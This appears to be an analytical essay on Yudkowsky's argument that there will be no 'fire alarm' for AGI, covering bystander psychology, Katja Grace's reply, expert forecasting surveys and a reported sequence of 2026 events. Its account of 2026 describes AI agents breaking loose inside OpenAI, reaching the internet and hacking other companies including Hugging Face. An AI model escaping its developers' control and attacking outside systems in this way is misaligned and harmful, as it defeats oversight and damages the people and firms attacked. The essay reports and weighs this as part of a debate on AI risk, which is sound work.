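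Yudkowsky argues that people who hesitate at the sight of smoke lack social permission to act, and that a fire alarm gives it to them. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. He couldn't remember leaving a building for an alarm and finding that there had been a real fire. If people hesitated at smoke because they thought a fire too unlikely, they should hesitate even more when they hear an alarm. He thinks they instead get up and leave, and infers that the smoke had already given them enough evidence.

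On this account, a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Once it rings, nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" for any sign that has this effect, and he predicted that there would be none for AGI.

The 2008 chapter describes mistaken estimates, but even a person with a reasonable estimate may not act on it, because they mistake the fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the facts. Better information would not help such a person much.

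The smoke experiment only partly supports this. Students who had stayed in the room said afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. Latané and Darley were inclined to believe them, and to conclude that the others' calm had changed how they interpreted the smoke. If so, the students lacked evidence of a fire, or thought they did, and permission to leave would not have been enough. But students who didn't want to look scared might also have persuaded themselves that there was no fire, and then sincerely said so. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

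People may also obey alarms for reasons unrelated to evidence or embarrassment. One reader of the essay pointed out that schools drill children to leave when the bell rings. But another said that hearing an alarm made him feel even more uncertain than seeing smoke, and that he normally ignored alarms.

Common knowledge can even make people less likely to act. The Psychologist described an online game in which more than 2,000 people played market traders earning $1 a day. Sometimes the market manager needed one trader's help. Whoever helped lost half a day's earnings, but if nobody did, every trader lost the full dollar. The researchers varied what players knew about each other's knowledge, and in one version everyone heard the request at once over a loudspeaker. When the request was common knowledge, players in groups of five were less likely to help than players in pairs.

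Self-interest is enough to produce this result. Suppose each player helps with probability *p*, and the group has *n* members. A player who does nothing loses the dollar only if all the others do nothing too, so helping and not helping are equally attractive when

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.5

In a pair, each person has a 50% chance of helping, and someone helps 75% of the time. In a group of five, each person's chance falls to about 16%, and someone helps 58% of the time.

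In a burning building, each person gains by leaving, whatever the others do. Research on AI safety is more like the market, because everyone benefits from it no matter who does the work. Even if an alarm removed all embarrassment, people would still have a reason to let others pay for the research.

### A test for one's own uncertainty

Yudkowsky offers readers a way to check whether his diagnosis applies to them. He asks those who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but find this too uncertain to act on, to imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate and agrees on what it is right to do at those odds, though the evidence about AGI is no better. If acting would then feel very different, he says, their hesitation was not really about the possibility that AGI will take longer.

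The test is useful, but it can mislead. Agreement from everyone else would normally be a good reason to trust your estimate more, and it is hard to ignore that when you imagine they agree. Some actions are also worthwhile only if others join in. A government might reasonably refuse to restrict its own AI companies while other countries do nothing, but agree to the same restrictions if every country adopted them. The test works best for things one person can usefully do alone, such as spending an afternoon thinking about the problem. If you would do that only with everyone else's approval, your reluctance probably comes from concern about what they think.

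### Do fire alarms work this way?

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, wrote a long reply to the essay. She provisionally accepts that people show less caution when others are watching, but she mainly objects to the idea that people are paralysed until an alarm frees them.

Grace first argues that people often ignore real fire alarms. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing as well. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and moved quickly once a person in a high-visibility vest told them to leave. Grace also collected a month's worth of tweets from people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and elsewhere. The tweets are weak evidence, since few people post about an ordinary evacuation and some of the alarms may have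 been drills. But Yudkowsky's inference depends on his claim that people readily obey alarms, and he gave no figures for that claim.

Grace thinks alarms work in several ways at once:

- They wake people who are asleep and alert people in other parts of the building. She suspects this is a large part of the benefit.
- They carry authority. Students leave a dormitory because the university will make trouble for them if they stay.
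- They give people impersonal evidence to point to. Someone who gets up to look for a fire when the alarm rings seems sensible, while someone who says they can smell smoke may seem nervous.
- They are painfully loud, which gives even the least frightened person a reason to go outside.

Common knowledge may play a part, but Grace argues that if people know others sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone now accepts that they should leave.

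Most of these effects can also come in small amounts. A survey in which AI researchers give a serious chance of disaster lets a worried person cite something other than their own fear, even if it convinces only a few listeners. Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger gradually like this. One person asks casually whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. The worry grows with each exchange that doesn't dispel it. Once one person has left the building, the next can follow more easily.

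Grace finds the same pattern in other risks, though she offers these cases as quick impressions rather than careful histories. Concern about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew until it led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, though other scientists objected throughout. An American scientific report in 1976 seems to have prompted several countries to ban the gases that damage the ozone layer, but researchers had already been worried enough to investigate. The bombing of Hiroshima comes closest to an alarm that the whole world heard at once, but Japan still had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

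### Is the calm group making a mistake?

Groups and individuals react differently to smoke, but that doesn't show which is wrong. Grace points out that three people have more information between them than one. If all three are doubtful, staying put may be sensible. Perhaps people tend to overreact when they are alone, and being with others corrects this. The students in the smoke experiment were in no danger, so those who decided there was no fire were right.

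This last point is less damaging than it seems. The researchers designed the smoke to look like a sign of fire, and a student should judge it by how it looked. The argument from shared information also works only if people actually share their information. In pluralistic ignorance, each person treats the others' calm as independent evidence that all is well, but they may be calm only because everyone else is.

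Grace also questions whether people hold back because they fear looking afraid. The students in the seizure experiment held back even though the other listeners could not see them. She suggests that walking out of a room may be awkward because it amounts to asking the others to follow, which is embarrassing if they don't. On a politically divisive subject such as climate change, a person who expresses alarm in public can even win support from one side, though the other side mocks them.

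She still guesses that social pressure discourages caution somewhat more than it encourages it. Her advice differs from Yudkowsky's mainly for people who have looked at the evidence and decided that AGI needs no action yet. She thinks they should not start acting merely because no alarm will ring, but should keep watching the evidence and allow for the likelihood that they and others are playing down their worries.

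She adds that people build fire alarms, so they could build something similar for AI. An organisation could decide in advance which developments would require stopping a project, and give someone the authority to stop it. People can write such a rule long before an emergency without looking frightened, and those who follow it later don't have to look frightened either, because they are doing their jobs.

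### Whether gradual concern comes in time

A commenter on Grace's essay accepted that most risks have no fire alarm but argued that this is the problem, because people respond badly when nothing creates common knowledge. The commenter's examples included the international response to COVID-19, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and continuing global warming.

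These cases show that gradual concern can arrive too late, but they are weaker evidence of why. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. The engineers had voiced their fear but lacked the authority to stop the launch, which is closer to Grace's account of how alarms work. In the COVID-19 pandemic, people also disagreed about which precautions were worth taking, and common knowledge of the danger would not have settled that. A list of disasters also leaves out cases in which gradual concern was enough, or nearly enough, such as ozone depletion.

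Grace writes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She and Yudkowsky disagree about whether concern can build up fast enough without a single decisive moment. That depends partly on how much time there is between the first worrying signs and the danger itself, which psychology experiments can't measure.

### Private worry about AI

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, a fellow AI safety researcher, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the chapter "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", they argue that officials and scientists who worry about AI hold back for fear of sounding alarmist. If so, each person's silence makes it harder for others to speak. But they are campaigners, and people who share their worries are more likely to confide in them, so their experience can't show how common this silence is.

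A survey could test the idea by asking officials, scientists or the public how worried they are about AI and how worried they think their peers are. Pluralistic ignorance predicts that people will underestimate their peers' worry. Researchers could then tell some of them the true figure and see whether correcting the mistake changes what they are willing to say or do. If people guess correctly, hidden concern can't explain much of the inaction, and those who say they are uncertain may simply be uncertain.

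## Whether a clear warning would come, and what has happened since 2017

People who hide their worry about AI might speak up if some event made the danger plain. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of AGI would make it plain. He also argued that postponing work on AI safety until a sign appears is a bad plan, whatever one thinks about group psychology.

### Starting before the danger is close

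Yudkowsky used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien fleet due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky added that anyone who thought it too early to act should have a timetable of what to begin and when, and that anyone without one was just procrastinating.

The comparison assumes that early work is useful, and in 2017 nobody knew what kind of machine to prepare for. Yudkowsky mentioned the problem of getting a program that learns from rewards to identify the right goal in a model of its surroundings, but the systems that later led the field started as language models trained on text. Still, his proposal took so little time that it made sense even if some of the work was wasted. He said that anyone who planned to work on the problem later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the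 best scheme they could, assuming AGI would resemble current technology, and then publish it.

Outsiders also struggle to see a breakthrough coming, because its timing depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges the difficulty by what they know themselves. Better tools also make the work easier over time. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years pass before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. Though informal, the poll weakens the argument of researchers who think AGI must be far off because their own work feels so hard.

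### Wright, Fermi and a 20-sided die

Even inventors have misjudged how close they were to success. Yudkowsky's first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in 1903. Wright admitted to the remark in a speech in France in 1908. He had made it after a disappointing season of glider trials, and the brothers kept working, so it may reflect his mood more than his considered estimate.

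The second example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who Yudkowsky says was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Fermi ran the first one in 1942. According to his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Both accounts imply the same odds, but Fermi had not ruled out a chain reaction if he gave it a 10% chance, and he was doing experiments on the question within months. Rabi's answer supports Yudkowsky better than Fermi's estimate does, because it shows that a modest probability can be enough reason to act.

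A reader of the essay gave a reason for caution about such cases. Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1. If *E* is the expected number of rolls, then

*E* = 1 + (19/20)*E*

because you always make one roll, and 19 times out of 20 you are back where you started. This gives *E* = 20, and it holds before every roll, including the one that produces the 1. Someone who forecasts 20 more rolls at that point is off by 19 and has made no mistake.

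Wright's remark could have been a forecast of this kind. A constant 2% chance of success each year gives an expected wait of fifty years, but also a 4% chance of success within two years. To show that inventors are biased, we would need a large set of their forecasts, including those from decades when nothing happened. Yudkowsky gives a few forecasts, which he chose because they failed, though he grants that people also said "decades" when success really was decades away.

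The die example still supports his practical argument. At 2% a year, the chance of the event within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so a person who expects to wait fifty years can't treat the next ten as safe.

Unlike dice, technologies give clues about what is coming. Yudkowsky replies that people only know afterwards which clues mattered, because of hindsight bias. His 2008 chapter gives the *Challenger* disaster as an example. Preventing it would have meant attending to the warnings about the seal that failed and to every other warning that looked equally serious at the time.

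### Forecasts without a model

Yudkowsky suspected that most of the confident claims that AGI was far off were not based on any model of progress. At one conference, most members of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years.

After a silence, the panellists tentatively named two tasks. One was a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was solving Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. For example, if councillors refuse protesters a permit because "they" fear violence, the program must work out who "they" are. Programs were scoring between 50% and 60%, and one panellist felt confident they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years. A breakthrough a few months later still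 fell short of 80%. The forecast seems to have held, but only narrowly, since programs reached about 90% in 2019.

Yudkowsky cared more about the silence, because someone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should find it easy to name something it can't do in two. But the panellists may have stayed silent because they were afraid of looking foolish. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that they all knew Hassabis would have DeepMind do whatever they named.

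A survey gives stronger evidence. Katja Grace, who later wrote the reply to the essay, and her colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers about full automation. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A random subset was asked about every *task* instead and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. One reader objected that the wording might not explain the difference. The occupations group had first given dates for four particular jobs and then for one they expected to be automated especially late, so they may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent.

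This objection changes the explanation, but an estimate that shifts by 77 years because of the preceding questions is no more reliable than one that shifts because of a word. The gap also persisted in the 2023 round, when 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. These shifts suggest that researchers had little basis for their long-range estimates, though they don't show whether the estimates were too early or too late.

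Yudkowsky had described the underlying bias, overconfidence, in 2008. In one study he cites, people answered 1,000 questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the true figure. If their confidence had been justified, about 20 of the true figures would have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In another study, seven well-known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the ranges contained it.

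Yudkowsky included himself among the overconfident. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he dismissed in the chapter as "complete gibberish". The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he also once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a person can be overconfident and still be right.

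By 2017 Yudkowsky thought nobody could reliably forecast the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead, although people could sometimes say useful things about its consequences. Yet his claim that "there will be no fire alarm" is a confident forecast about how millions of people will react over many years. He based it on the history of flight and nuclear power, and on a general view of how institutions behave.

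### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky calls this view the law of continued failure. He says a country careless enough to protect everyone's bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not respond competently when a hundred million of them leak, because a country that could respond well would already have chosen better passwords. By the same reasoning, authorities who dismissed AGI in 2017 would keep making mistakes after a sign that it was five years away.

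His evidence came from raising money for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), his research organisation. People who had given one year tended to give again the next, while people who planned to give "next year" often still had the same plan a year later. He acknowledged exceptions, such as students who waited until they had good jobs and then donated.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. Britain had no official safety check on new medicines when thalidomide injured hundreds of babies there, and in 1963 it set up a committee to provide one. Institutions can learn from a disaster they survive, but to prevent extinction they would have to learn from smaller incidents, so it matters how they respond to early ones.

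### What would count as an alarm

To refute the prediction, a sign would have to appear before AGI and make it common knowledge that it is time to act and acceptable to do so. Almost no sign could meet that standard if it is taken literally, and Grace's examples suggest that even real fire alarms don't. A fairer test is whether most people with power over AI come to agree that it is dangerous and that something must be done, and know that the others agree.

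Yudkowsky expected every warning sign to remain arguable, because the first impressive tasks a computer manages will tend to be those that people had wrongly thought required general intelligence. When the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess is easier than it looks. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, owed more to general methods, but people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy.

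ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, posed the same problem on a larger scale. Yudkowsky had written that some leading scientists would believe AGI was imminent once a machine seemed smart in conversation. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to millions of people, and experts disagreed about what that meant.

In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A shorter statement the same year put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, so nobody could still say that only cranks worried about extinction. But the attention faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*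 (2026) recalls that people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "we moved on".

### The events of 2026

The next signs were harder to ignore. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the first year after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. It reports that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and an outside investigation in August showed that things had been much worse. The delay supports Yudkowsky's earlier point that outsiders know less than the people at the leading projects. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded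 urgent action.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the danger. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says this fairly ordinary departure reached a huge audience because the Hugging Face attack and a mathematical breakthrough had already unsettled people. In the breakthrough, OpenAI's models and several mathematicians solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize.

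These events settled the matter for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Twenty years earlier, he and his colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped and hacked websites, or when AI solved problems of that rank. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that both have now happened, that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes, and that people who keep inventing new tests instead of changing their minds are playing a "shell game". Aaronson had named his signs in advance and changed his mind when they came, which Yudkowsky thought people would rarely do.

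On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history and noted that apparently almost no one had yet understood any of the proofs. In November someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still several years away. He advised against being sure. The next morning he woke to the news that Anthropic's models had proved it, as he relates in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

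Companies and legislators have also acted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

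### Respectable, but still disputed

Much of this fits Grace's view that concern builds gradually, as each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 50% in 2025. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writes that the view that a rush to superintelligence would carry at least a 10% risk of extinction has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, already gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

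People now talk about AI more freely than Yudkowsky expected. He imagined that very near the end it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten years off. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at early 2028 if nobody slows development down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says AIs could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause.

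Yudkowsky also predicted that any general panic would come from bad reasoning, perhaps after a Hollywood film, and would focus on trivial dangers. That part of his forecast looks wrong, because the alarm of September 2026 followed real incidents and was about extinction.

Yudkowsky's central prediction has held up better. Lambert accepts that AI could cause disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but he thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also thinks that many employees of the leading companies have lost touch with the outside world. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked from the audience why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) concluded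 that few people outside a small community take the warnings very seriously. One audience's reaction is weak evidence, but Lambert follows AI closely and knows about the incidents, so ignorance of them can't explain his disagreement.

People who agree on the danger may still not know what to do about it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not said what to do. The bills in Congress differ on whether a company would need approval before releasing a model. Amodei chose a delay of weeks, while Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

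Yudkowsky has kept to the social part of his argument, for example in an interview for Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). His view of timing has become more definite. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In their anniversary review, Yudkowsky and colleagues say a lot has changed in a year and ask for "all hands on deck".

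Even some people who expect superintelligence very soon think that Washington needs another shock. Jurkovic recommends pressing AI companies and the state of California for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, within six to twelve months. He recommends lobbying the federal government for the same thing only if a major incident occurs that is about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.
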